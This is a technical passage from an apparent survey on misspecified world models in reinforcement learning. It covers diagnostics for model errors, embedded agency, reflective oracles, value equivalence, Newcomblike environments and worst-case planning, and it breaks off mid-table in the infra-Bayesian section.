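As the data grow, the held-out loss of a well-trained model falls towards a floor. If the model class contains the true dynamics, this floor is their entropy, and a maximum-likelihood model with $d$ parameters fitted to $n$ transitions is typically about $d/(2n)$ nats above it when $n$ is large. With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 transitions, the gap is about 0.005 nats. If the class is misspecified, the floor is higher by the smallest KL divergence from the true dynamics to any model in the class.

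A curve that is still falling suggests that more data will help, while a plateau suggests that more data of the same kind won't. The height of the plateau is again entropy plus error, but a second curve from a larger model class can separate the two. If the second curve levels off lower, as it does for the courier (0.362 against 0.405), the smaller class was misspecified.

The smaller model class may be wrong even if a larger network does no better, because bad training can hide the larger network's benefit, as it may have done for MBPO on the Control Suite.

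### Predicted and observed returns

The tests so far treat all errors alike, whereas comparing a policy's predicted return with its actual return measures the error in the quantity the agent is meant to maximize. If the robot works only in room 2, the model predicts an average return of 0.10 per jump, but the actual average is −3.5. The return from a single jump there has a standard deviation of 1.5, so after nine jumps the observed average would typically be about seven standard errors below the prediction.

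However, errors can cancel in an average. If a tenth of the jobs are in room 2, the real average is also 0.10, and the comparison shows no error even though the robot loses 3.5 on each of those jobs. The comparison also covers only policies that the agent runs, so it can't detect a model that wrongly predicts a low return for a route the agent never takes.

Logged data are a poor substitute for running the policy. Suppose a human operator crosses the ice only when it looks solid and slips 10% of the time, but the log doesn't record how the ice looked. A model fitted to the log would predict that a robot crossing every day also slips 10% of the time. If the robot actually slips half the time, no test on held-out parts of the same log would reveal the error. Yu and colleagues point out that predicting the effect of an action from logs requires that no such hidden factor influenced the choice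 of action, and that the log contains enough examples of the alternatives. They add that models trained on videos of people usually don't meet these conditions, because another learned model has to infer the actions.

Even accurate reward predictions may not rule out misspecification. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) cites a study by Vakalis (2026), which found that a good fit to rewards neither reveals nor guarantees that a model responds correctly to interventions.

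### When an ensemble agrees

Disagreement within an ensemble can miss an error that all the networks share, because it measures only how their errors differ.

Suppose the courier fits its single slip probability to many separate samples, each of 10,000 attempts with a tenth of them on the ice. The estimates will cluster around 0.14 with a standard deviation of about 0.0035. The true probability on the ice is 0.5, so the estimates are too low there by about 0.36, roughly a hundred times the standard deviation. More data would reduce the standard deviation, but the error on the ice would stay at about 0.36.

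Ensemble disagreement is better at detecting a lack of data, because networks with different starting weights often extrapolate differently. But they may also extrapolate in the same way and agree on a wrong answer. An ensemble of models from different classes is a better check on misspecification. If one member had separate slip probabilities for the two surfaces, its predictions for the ice would differ from the others'.

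### A program with a missing rule

All these tests can miss a rare error. Suppose a rule matters in one transition in 1,000. If a model lacks the rule, the chance that 1,000 independent checks all miss the error is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 checks.

Transitions from the same game are not independent, which can make detection much harder. If games last 100 transitions and the rule affects ten transitions in one game out of 100, it still matters in one transition in 1,000. But 1,000 transitions now come from only ten games, and there is a 90% chance that none of them involves the rule.

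Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied this problem in world models written as programs. A language model reads a game's rules and some sample play, then writes code that simulates the game. A search algorithm uses the code to plan. The program is usually accepted if it correctly predicts every transition in a sample of random games.

The main experiment used a small chess-like game with an added rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. This rule decides only 2.5% of random games, but competent players reach the move limit in a quarter to a half of games, depending on the measurement. In a test of 40 random games, the chance that the rule never decides a game is $(1-0.025)^{40}$, or about 36%.

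Aguilar Martín asked the language model for 20 programs without telling it about the rule. Nine passed the test with 100% accuracy, and none of their samples contained a game decided by the rule. Planners using these nine programs scored 0.345 against a planner with the true rules, where an even match would give about 0.5. Other flaws in the code could explain some of that deficit, but a hand-written program that lacked only this rule also scored lower, at 0.404 compared with 0.495 for the true rules, over 2,400 games each. The hand-written program still agreed with the true game on more than 98% of the states its planner visited.

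Testing on games between competent planners revealed the missing rule but didn't fix the program. In a test with one program per condition, the language model did not add the rule even when shown 54 real examples of it. When the written instructions stated the rule, the language model coded it correctly at once.

In a second game, with hidden information, a program passed all 8,156 checks but lost every time. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a trusted planner produced four errors, enough to reject the program. This fix requires a planner that already plays the true game well.

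Aguilar Martín designed both games to show the problem. In simpler games with complete rules, programs that passed the test were also right, or almost entirely right, about the states their planners visited. The problem is not strictly misspecification, since the true rules can be written as a program. But a missing rule would be just as hard to find with random games if the model class couldn't express it.

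### Diagnostics for latent world models

Latent world models are harder to test because they predict learned representations, and errors in these have no obvious scale. Several groups in 2026 proposed diagnostics and compared them with planning success rates. The table gives the rank correlation between each diagnostic and the success rates, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order.

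| Diagnostic | Models compared | Correlation with success | Alternative measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIScore | 103 saved models, three tasks | 0.91 | 0.61 (recovering physical state from the code) |
| VIScore | 23 saved models from four other methods | 0.75 | 0.32 (the same) |
| Recovering actions from real transitions | Saved models on OGBench-Cube | 0.81 | 0.50 (prediction loss) |
| Stability under visual changes | 24 pairs of models, comparing changes in score and success | 0.84 | None reported |

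*VIScore* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1. The first compares a rollout's error with the error the task can tolerate, and is 0.68 when the typical error is half the tolerance. The second measures whether different actions lead to distinguishable futures.

The third tests whether a planner can exploit the model. It sets a state that an expert reached as the goal, then searches for actions that the model predicts will get closer to that goal than the expert's own actions. A perfect deterministic model would predict that the expert's actions reach the goal exactly, so if the search finds something better, the model has an error. The test runs 64 such trials, and the score is lower when a larger share of them find an error.

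On OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, VIScore's correlation was −0.29. Wu and colleagues explain that success depends on whether the gripper catches the cube, which their score doesn't measure. The models' success rates also differed by no more than the measurement noise, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about the score.

In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more varied models on the same task. They trained a small network to infer the agent's action from the real codes before and after it. If this is difficult, the codes blur the effects of different actions, and a planner can't choose well between them. They also trained a second network on the model's predicted transitions and tested each network on the other's data. In some models, the second network recovered actions easily from predicted transitions but failed on real ones, because the predictions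 encoded the action in a way that the real codes did not.

A training experiment supports the distinction. Training the model so that actions could be recovered from real transitions raised success on OGBench-Cube from 74% to 84%, while using predicted transitions instead raised it only to 78%.

The last row of the table comes from An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*. They add noise, blur or a similar change to the camera images, roll the model forward from the original and altered images with the same actions, and measure how far the two predictions diverge. This divergence is an upper bound on how much the visual change can alter the prediction error. As with an ensemble, the two predictions can agree and both be wrong. A model that gives every image nearly the same code will have low divergence, so they also check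 that different states remain distinguishable. One such collapsed model had the lowest divergence in its comparison but succeeded in only 33% of episodes, while the others succeeded in at least 96%.

The correlations come from different sets of models, so they don't show which diagnostic is best. A low score also doesn't show that misspecification is the cause, since a badly trained large network would score poorly too.

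### Missing data and harmless errors

No test can find an error in a region with no data, as Aguilar Martín shows in a short proof. If two models differ only where the sample contains no transitions, they make identical predictions for everything in the sample, so any score based on those predictions is the same for both. Only prior knowledge, such as a written rule, can favour the right one. An agent can notice that it has little data about a region, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that the model is wrong there.

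An error that a test detects may not affect the agent's success. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, carried out the action sequences that the planners of two released models had considered. On a maze task, the sequence that scored best at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one from the same search. The agent still succeeded in 91% of episodes, helped by a wide search and replanning from new observations.

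A tester with a simulator can measure the harm from a model's errors by replacing the model with the true dynamics. *IMWM* found that this swap brought little improvement, but limits the finding to the planner's original search budget and measure of distance to the goal. Aguilar Martín proves an upper limit on the harm that holds even without a simulator. In a game scored from 0 to 1, a model's errors can't lower the expected score by more than the probability that the planner consults the model in a region where it is wrong.

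The size of a misfit in standard deviations is a poor guide to how much it harms decisions. In room 1, the model is off by 6 standard deviations, which the residuals would reveal, but the robot is still right to jump because the true and fitted probabilities are both above 0.8. Suppose a third room has a true success probability of 0.79. The robot would still jump there, losing 0.05 on average. In 100 jumps, the model predicts 82 successes and about 79 occur. That gap is less than one standard deviation, so a check of the residuals would probably miss the error even though it changes the decision.

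## Why is an embedded agent's environment outside its hypothesis class?

A courier robot that uses one slip probability for two surfaces has a misspecified model because its designer chose too small a hypothesis class. An embedded agent is part of the environment it reasons about, and it seems to have the same problem for a reason that no designer can remove. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why by comparing two characters.

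Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent inside its environment can't store even one fully accurate hypothesis about it. They compare two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the real world, inside the environment she wants to influence, so she is smaller than it. A fully detailed model of that environment would have to include all of Emmy, and therefore the model itself.

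Most theories of rational agency describe Alexei. The best known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal reinforcement learner, which gives some prior probability to every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so its hypothesis class excludes worlds that contain AIXI.

### What realizability buys

A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis $h$ in its class a prior probability $\pi(h)$ and adjusts these probabilities as observations arrive. The probability it assigns to a whole sequence of observations $e$ is the weighted average $P(e)=\sum_h\pi(h)\,h(e)$. This is at least $\pi(h)\,h(e)$ for every hypothesis, so

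$$-\log P(e)\le-\log h(e)+\log\frac{1}{\pi(h)}.$$

The agent's total log loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most a fixed amount, no matter how long the sequence is. For a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1000, the limit is 6.9 nats.

Under realizability, the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, so the limit applies to it too. The agent's expected excess loss per observation therefore falls to zero, and its predictions converge to the true probabilities. Without realizability, the agent is only guaranteed to predict about as well as the best of its wrong hypotheses.

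Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up 75% of the time or 25% of the time. It starts with equal confidence in both. After each flip, the odds in favor of the 75% hypothesis are 3 to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 10,000 flips, that difference is typically about 100 in either direction, so the agent is almost certain of one hypothesis, at odds of more than $10^{47}$ to one. It will eventually switch to the other, and it will keep switching forever, because a Bayesian agent usually settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth and these two are equally close. If the agent can pay a fee of 0.1 to bet 1 on a flip at even odds, it will keep betting because it expects to gain 0.4 per bet, although it actually loses 0.1 on average.

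Demski and Garrabrant list such endless oscillation and poor calibration among the possible consequences of non-realizability, together with bad estimates of averages and hidden variables and failure to identify causal structure. They add that AIXI's guarantee for its predictions survives without realizability, since AIXI predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, but the known optimality results for its actions all assume that the environment is in its class. (Robust methods and infra-Bayesianism, which plan for sets of environments instead of single ones, are attempts to do without this assumption.)

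They object to AIXI because it defines rationality by making the agent much larger than its world. They would accept an idealisation that nobody could run if it helped to explain practical agents. A reader commenting on *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of the argument, goes further and doubts that an ideal theory could ever guide an embedded agent, because such theories often recommend searching all practical strategies and following the best, and that search is itself impractical.

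### Three ways to fall short

The first reason for non-realizability is that the agent is smaller than its environment. Suppose a world consists of 100 switches, and a robot consists of 10 of them. The robot has 1,024 possible states, so it can store at most 1,024 different models. The world has about $10^{30}$ states, and there are far more possible rules for how one state leads to the next. Nearly all of these rules are outside any class the robot could store. The robot could store a few of them, such as the rule that each of the other 90 switches copies one of the robot's own, so size makes non-realizability likely but not certain.

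Self-reference can rule out a correct model even when memory is plentiful. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, someone has to map the final route of a road that is still being built, but the builders will see the map and choose a route that contradicts it. With only two possible routes, the map needs just one bit, but it will be wrong whichever value that bit takes.

An ordinary dynamics model would avoid this paradox by treating the map as an action. It could learn the true rule that the road takes whichever route the map doesn't show. The paradox returns when the model also has to predict the map, as a model of the whole world must. Even a correct self-model can cause problems. If an agent is certain that it will take a five-dollar bill, then taking a ten-dollar bill instead has probability zero, so the expected value conditional on taking the ten is undefined.

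The third reason is that other agents may be modelling this one. Suppose two couriers choose between two gates at the same moment. The first earns 1 if they choose the same gate, and the second earns 1 if they choose different gates. They can't both predict the other's choice with certainty, because the first would then match the second's choice while the second avoided the first's. Even if each has a complete copy of the other's program and runs it to predict the other, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither finishes.

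In this third case, enlarging the hypothesis class can leave the environment outside it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes two agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every policy in the class cooperates until a fixed time (possibly never) or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. Whatever an agent's prior over these policies, its best response is also one of them, so each agent's class contains the other's behaviour. Adding tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, can change the best response. An agent that has defected may now do best to cooperate again, in case its opponent is playing tit-for-tat. No policy in the enlarged class defects first and then returns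 to cooperation, so the class no longer contains the agents' own best responses.

### Can a part describe the whole?

An exact model of the world could fit inside an agent without contradiction, because a part can contain a complete description of the whole. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, fit in a few sentences, but the grid can simulate any computer. If the grid started from a simple pattern, a short program inside it could describe everything that will ever happen there, including the program itself. Self-description doesn't require endlessly nested copies. A program can print its own source code by storing a template and printing it twice, once as instructions and once as data.

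Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, but argue that it could still work out the consequences only very approximately. Suppose a world has a million cells that all update at every step, and a robot is made of 1,000 of them. If each of the robot's cells could work out one other cell's next value per step, the robot would need 1,000 steps to simulate one step of the world, so its prediction would come 999 steps late. Shortcuts exist for regular systems such as planetary orbits, but not for every computation the world might contain. Even a faster robot couldn't always predict itself, because it could finish the prediction and then do the opposite.

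Whether the environment is in the class therefore depends on what counts as a model. An agent may be able to store the true description of its environment but not compute the probabilities it implies in time to plan with them. Bayesian learning needs these probabilities too, since an agent can't raise the probability of a hypothesis for a correct prediction without knowing what the hypothesis predicts. For beliefs about mathematics, Demski and Garrabrant point to a stronger result based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. No computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so a prior that an agent could compute contains no correct hypothesis.

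### The grain of truth and reflective oracles

Game theorists call the multi-agent form of realizability a grain of truth. An agent's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the policies the other agents follow. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that if Bayesian agents whose priors have a grain of truth play the same game repeatedly, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing only its own policy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. For two decades, researchers had only solutions for small classes, such as one for the prisoner's dilemma, and several impossibility results.

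Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A question consists of a program $T$ and a probability $p$. For programs that always output 0 or 1, the oracle $O$ must satisfy

$$\Pr(T=1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,p)=1,\qquad \Pr(T=1)<p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,p)=0.$$

When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

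Suppose the road builders are a program that queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to build the northern route, then builds the southern route if the answer is yes and the northern route if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the builders would always go south, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the builders go north with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule then allows either answer. The couriers at the gates can avoid their regress similarly. Each consults the oracle instead of running the other's program, and both can correctly believe that the other will choose each gate half the time.

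The class of all policies that use the oracle contains every computable policy and the best responses to suitable priors over the class. This restores realizability for agents that model one another, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour in an unknown environment. A Bayesian agent may avoid an action that it wrongly believes is dangerous, and so never learn the truth. Leike and colleagues therefore prove convergence for agents that use Thompson sampling. Such an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for it for a while, and then picks again. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say that Leike's paper, which two of them co-wrote, didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

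No real agent has such an oracle. A program can produce a series of answers that converge to a reflective oracle's, but it can't determine when they are close enough. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify assuming that all the agents share the same oracle, since different oracles can answer the same question differently. They consider this assumption more reasonable for a single agent that predicts its own future actions. Reflective oracles therefore deal with self-reference and mutual modelling by giving the agent more computing power than any real agent has, so they don't solve the problem of size.

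Recent work extends the approach to agents that are uncertain about themselves. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) replace hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about "universes", which include the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Using reflective oracles again, they report a grain of truth for a class that includes all computable universes. These agents can treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents, so two identical copies may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies the more direct approach of applying a universal prior like AIXI's to actions and observations together. Useful guarantees about the agent's own actions are hard to find with this approach, so the paper assumes the worst case, that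 an adversary chooses them.

### The big world hypothesis

Some reinforcement learning researchers have reached a similar premise without starting from self-reference. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes Javed and Sutton's (2024) big world hypothesis as the claim that the world is bigger than the agent. The agent may therefore be unable to learn a fixed optimal solution, and should keep updating an approximate one. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) explains that a small agent in a big world must choose which information to take in, keep and discard.

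The two rooms with ditches, where a jump gains 0.5 on average in room 1 and loses 3.5 in room 2, show why tracking can help. Suppose a robot can store only one probability and alternates between 1,000 jobs in one room and 1,000 in the other. With any fixed probability, it can do no better than stay put and earn nothing. If it instead watches another robot jump once per job and moves its estimate 2% of the way towards each result, it starts jumping about 100 jobs after entering room 1 and stops about 7 jobs after entering room 2. It then earns about 0.21 per job on average, compared with 0.25 for a robot with a separate probability for each room. The tracking robot's model class is still misspecified, and tracking would not help if the rooms alternated at every job.

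Lewandowski and colleagues formalise the hypothesis by making the agent a finite part of an environment that can simulate any computer, as the Game of Life can. The size of the agent's internal state limits its capacity, so there are always behaviours it can't produce. They also prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal, but this result depends on the goal they give it, interactivity, which rewards behaviour that is complex but becomes predictable through learning. In their practical version, interactivity is zero by definition once the agent's predictor stops changing. By contrast, a courier choosing between two routes with fixed slip probabilities can stop learning once it knows the better route.

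### Why growing doesn't help enough

If the courier's hypothesis class is too small, its designer can fix it by adding a second slip probability, because the yard stays the same. Lewandowski and colleagues describe ordinary reinforcement learning the same way, since its environments usually have a limited capacity that a growing agent can exceed.

An embedded agent can't become larger than its environment, because anything it adds to itself is still part of that environment. If the robot made of 10 switches takes over 40 more, it has just enough switches to record the state of the other 50, with no room left for its own state or for any rule about what happens next. The extra switches may still greatly improve its predictions and choices. But they won't help it map a road whose builders are determined to make the map wrong, and if two couriers at the gates both double their computing power,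 each still has to predict someone with as much computing power as they have.

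## Do decision-aware models solve the embedded agent's problem?

A decision-aware model can leave out most of the environment, so it may fit inside an agent that is only a small part of that environment and cannot store a full model of it. This helps much less when the environment responds to the agent's own policy, because there may then be no ordinary dynamics model that gives the correct value for every policy.

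Researchers developed value equivalence for agents with limited capacity rather than for agents that are part of their environment, so applying it to embedded agents is an inference.

### The case for a small model

The robot described earlier consists of ten switches in a world of 100, which has about $10^{30}$ possible states. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 whenever one switch, the lamp, is on, and the lamp's next setting depends only on its current setting and the robot's action. A model with two states, lamp on and lamp off, is then enough to find the best policy. The model leaves out the other 99 switches, including the robot's, so it doesn't have to contain itself.

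Grimm and colleagues argued more generally in 2020 that, because an agent with limited capacity can represent only some policies and value functions, a model that is value equivalent for those serves it as well as a perfect one. For example, if the agent's value estimates are always weighted sums of 20 features, its model only has to give the correct expected reward and expected next value of each feature for every state and action, not the probability of each of the $10^{30}$ possible next states.

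### Choosing what to leave out

Even a model of this kind may be too large. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) points out that exact value equivalence still presumes an agent that can plan with complete fidelity to the environment. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, let the agent trade accuracy for simplicity. They define the distortion $d(M,\tilde M)$ between an environment and a simplified model as the largest squared difference between their Bellman updates, over all states and a chosen set of policies and functions. For a tolerance $D$, the agent looks for the simplified model that keeps the least information about the environment:

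$$\mathcal{R}(D)=\inf_{\tilde M}\ I(M;\tilde M)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[d(M,\tilde M)\big]\le D.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing $\tilde M$ reduces uncertainty about $M$. In each episode, the agent follows four steps:

1. Find the rule for simplifying environments that achieves this minimum under its current beliefs.
2. Draw one possible environment from those beliefs and simplify it.
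3. Follow the best policy for the simplified model.
4. Update its beliefs about the full environment.

Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\Gamma K\,\mathcal{R}(D)}+2KH\sqrt D,$$

where $\Gamma$ limits the squared regret per unit of information gained. Suppose $H=10$, $K=10{,}000$ and $\Gamma=100$, and an exactly value-equivalent model requires a million nats of information. With $D=0$, the bound is a million, which is useless because the agent can't lose more than 100,000. If a tolerance of 0.0001 reduces the requirement to 100 nats, the bound is 12,000. Arumugam and Van Roy assume that a finite $\Gamma$ exists and leave the proof to future work.

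If a designer instead knows how many bits the agent can acquire and keep, the same theory gives the smallest distortion possible with that many bits.

The approach depends on most of the environment having little effect on return. Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate this with an environment of $N$ parts, in which part $n$ adds at most $1/n$ to the reward per step, and suggest that the agent can ignore the later parts. But with a million parts, those after the first thousand could together add up to 6.9 per step, almost as much as the 7.5 from the first thousand. If part $n$ added at most $1/n^2$, the ignored parts could add only 0.001 per step.

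### An adequate model still has to exist

Value equivalence weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it. If the model has to be right for all policies and all functions, only the true environment qualifies, so an embedded agent that can't represent its environment has no adequate model. An adequate model is more likely to exist for a smaller set of policies and functions, but this still depends on the environment. If the lamp's next setting depended irregularly on the 89 switches outside the lamp and the robot, the robot could not store the rule.

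The agent's limits don't guarantee an adequate model either. If an agent groups states into clusters and gives each cluster a single value, its model needs only the probabilities of moving from each state to each cluster, but these can differ between states in the same cluster. The courier's model fails for this reason, because it uses one slip probability for both ice and path. Grimm and colleagues don't expect a perfect value-equivalent model to exist in general, but their experiments show that an imperfect one can still outperform a model fitted by maximum likelihood.

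Arumugam and Van Roy's agent must keep beliefs about the full environment and simplifies only the environments it samples from them, so an agent that can't represent the full environment can't run their algorithm exactly. Their bound is an average over environments drawn from the agent's prior and therefore gives no guarantee for an environment that the prior rules out.

Another difficulty is that the agent trains its model with estimated values. Let $v$ be its estimate of a policy's value function $V^\pi$, and suppose it fits the model so that $k$ of the model's updates match $n$ real ones when both start from $v$. In 2021, Grimm and colleagues showed that the model's $k$-step error on the true value function is then at most

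$$(\gamma^k+\gamma^n)\,\|V^\pi-v\|_\infty+\|\mathcal{T}_\pi^n v-\hat{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v\|_\infty.$$

Training can shrink the second term, but the first can't reach zero if the agent can't represent $V^\pi$. An embedded agent often can't, because the value may depend on details of the world that it has no room to store. Suppose the value estimate is always off by 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With $k=n=1$, the bound on the error in the policy's value is 198 even if the model fits the estimate perfectly, which is more than the maximum return of 100. With $k=n=100$, the bound falls to about 1.2, but the agent then has to match 100-step updates from the real environment.

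The model may also be wrong for policies unlike those it was trained on, as He found with MuZero. Embedded agents face a harder version of this problem, because a change of policy can change the environment. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the data favour careful driving. If every such car then drives carefully, other drivers learn to cut in front of them. Trips take longer than predicted from the data, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

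### A predictor that knows the policy

A smaller example shows that the problem can remain even with unlimited data and capacity. An agent chooses once between left and right, going left with probability $p$. A predictor knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of any coin flip, and it also guesses left with probability $p$. The agent earns 1 if its action differs from the guess and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is $2p(1-p)$. Always going left or always going right earns 0, while flipping a fair coin earns 1/2 on average.

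In any one-step model with a fixed expected reward for each action, the coin earns the average of the two actions' rewards. To give the two fixed policies their correct values, the model must assign both actions a reward of 0, but the coin then also earns 0, so no such model is value equivalent for all three policies. The closest one assigns both actions a reward of 1/4, which makes it off by 1/4 for each policy and ranks all three equally.

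The result that a properly value-equivalent model for all deterministic policies is enough for optimal planning also fails in this example. The model with two zero rewards gives the correct value for both deterministic policies. A planner using it may choose either one and get zero reward, because the only optimal policy is random. The proof relies on every MDP having a deterministic optimal policy, and this environment is not an MDP.

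Bell and colleagues call such environments Newcomblike decision processes, after Newcomb's puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues) similarly considers environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do.

Policy dependence doesn't always rule out a value-equivalent model. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10 if the predictor guessed that choice and 0 otherwise, and taking both boxes pays 5 more in either case. The predictor guesses "one box" with the same probability $p$ as the agent chooses it. The average reward is

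$$p\cdot10p+(1-p)(5+10p)=5+5p,$$

so a model with fixed rewards of 10 for one box and 5 for both boxes gives every policy its true value. Ordinary training would not find this model. In data from any single policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more on average, so a model fitted to those rewards would recommend both boxes, and the agent would end up with 5 instead of 10. The right model emerges only if the learner compares the returns of whole policies.

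Bell and colleagues prove a related result for model-free agents that learn action values. Under standard conditions on exploration and learning, if such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, which takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. In the left-or-right example, choosing by coin flip is ratifiable, but an agent that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally explores cannot converge to that policy, because it never chooses left and right with equal probability. Bell and colleagues leave model-based agents to future work.

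### Adding the prediction to the state

One reply is that the model's state leaves out the predictor's guess. If the state includes the guess, the reward depends only on the state and the action, as in an ordinary MDP.

But the probability of each guess still depends on the policy. If the model treats the probability of a left guess as a fixed $q$, the predicted expected reward is $p(1-q)+(1-p)q$. With $q=1/2$, every policy appears to earn 1/2, although always choosing left or always choosing right earns nothing. If the agent keeps re-estimating $q$ from recent guesses, it switches sides whenever the estimate crosses 1/2, and the predictor switches with it, so the agent earns 0 except possibly when it explores.

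The reply works in some cases. If other drivers base their expectations on the car's last 100 trips, a model can predict their behaviour from a state that includes those trips, without referring to the car's policy. Bell and colleagues also note that an ordinary MDP is enough for Newcomb's problem if the predictor guesses the action itself with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. Under those conditions, flipping a coin in the left-or-right example would be no better than making a fixed choice.

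The original predictor can be represented by a stranger model, in which the agent chooses twice without knowing which choice is real and which is the predictor's guess, and earns 1 if the two differ. A policy that goes left with probability $p$ has an expected reward of exactly $2p(1-p)$ in this model. But an ordinary planner, which can tell the two choices apart, would go left the first time and right the second, for a predicted reward of 1. The planner therefore has to be restricted to policies that treat both choices alike. Bell and colleagues mention the close relationship between Newcomblike problems and problems of imperfect memory.

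A designer can also treat the whole policy as a single action and learn its return directly. The reward for each value of $p$ is then fixed, and the agent can discover that 1/2 is best. The drawback is that even ten states and two actions, with probabilities in steps of 0.1, give $11^{10}$ policies, or about 26 billion. Bell and colleagues suggest learning a function that predicts return from a description of the policy, which avoids the problem in principle, but they don't know how practical it would be.

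### Planning for the worst case over a set

Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to restore realizability, but an agent can instead accept that no single model is right and plan with sets of distributions. In a robust decision process, each state-action pair has a set of possible next-state distributions. The next state may be drawn from any distribution in the set, and that distribution may differ each time the agent takes the same action in the same state.

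Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give a general definition. A model $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a closed, convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. The action's value is its worst-case expected reward:

$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}\big[r(a,o)\big].$$

The environment is consistent with the model if, after every possible history, the environment's distribution for each action lies in the model's set for that action. Several models can be consistent with one environment.

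A model that allows any success probability from 0.1 to 0.9 is consistent with both of the rooms with ditches. The worst-case value of a jump is −3.5, so a robot that can't tell the rooms apart stays put. It avoids a loss in room 2 but gives up the average gain of 0.5 in room 1.

Appel and Kosoy explain that most research on learning in robust decision processes still assumes realizability, but for the simulator in which the agent trains. The class can represent this simulator exactly, and each set is a ball of distributions around the simulator's prediction. Appel and Kosoy's agent learns from the real environment, and its sets can have other shapes. Their class only has to contain one model that is consistent with this environment. A model that allows every outcome is always consistent, but its guarantee is worthless, so a useful guarantee requires a consistent model that rules out enough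 bad outcomes.

Worst-case planning can solve the left-or-right problem with two simple models, neither of which is correct.

| Policy | True average | If the guess is always left | If the guess is always right | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The worst case equals the true value for all three policies, so the planner chooses the coin. This requires the planner to evaluate whole policies. If it took the worst case separately for each action, both actions and any mixture of them would be worth 0.

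The same caution fails in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor rewards the agent for being predictable. If the agent considers one model in which the closed box is full and another in which it is empty, the worst case is the empty box, and taking both boxes looks better. The agent needs a model in which the box's contents depend on its policy.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which extends worst-case planning to an agent that learns over time. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. They motivate it partly by the needs of embedded agents. Their agent averages over hypotheses when it has a reasonable prior for them and plans for the worst case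 when it doesn't.

Updating a set of hypotheses is harder than updating a single prior. Suppose a robot earns 1 if it rains. If the sun shines, it must choose between a safe job that pays 0.4 and a risky job that pays 1 if it succeeds. Under hypothesis A, the chance of sun is 0.9 and the risky job succeeds with probability 0.9. Under hypothesis B, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3.

| When the robot compares the jobs | Job | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case |
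|---|---|---|---|---|
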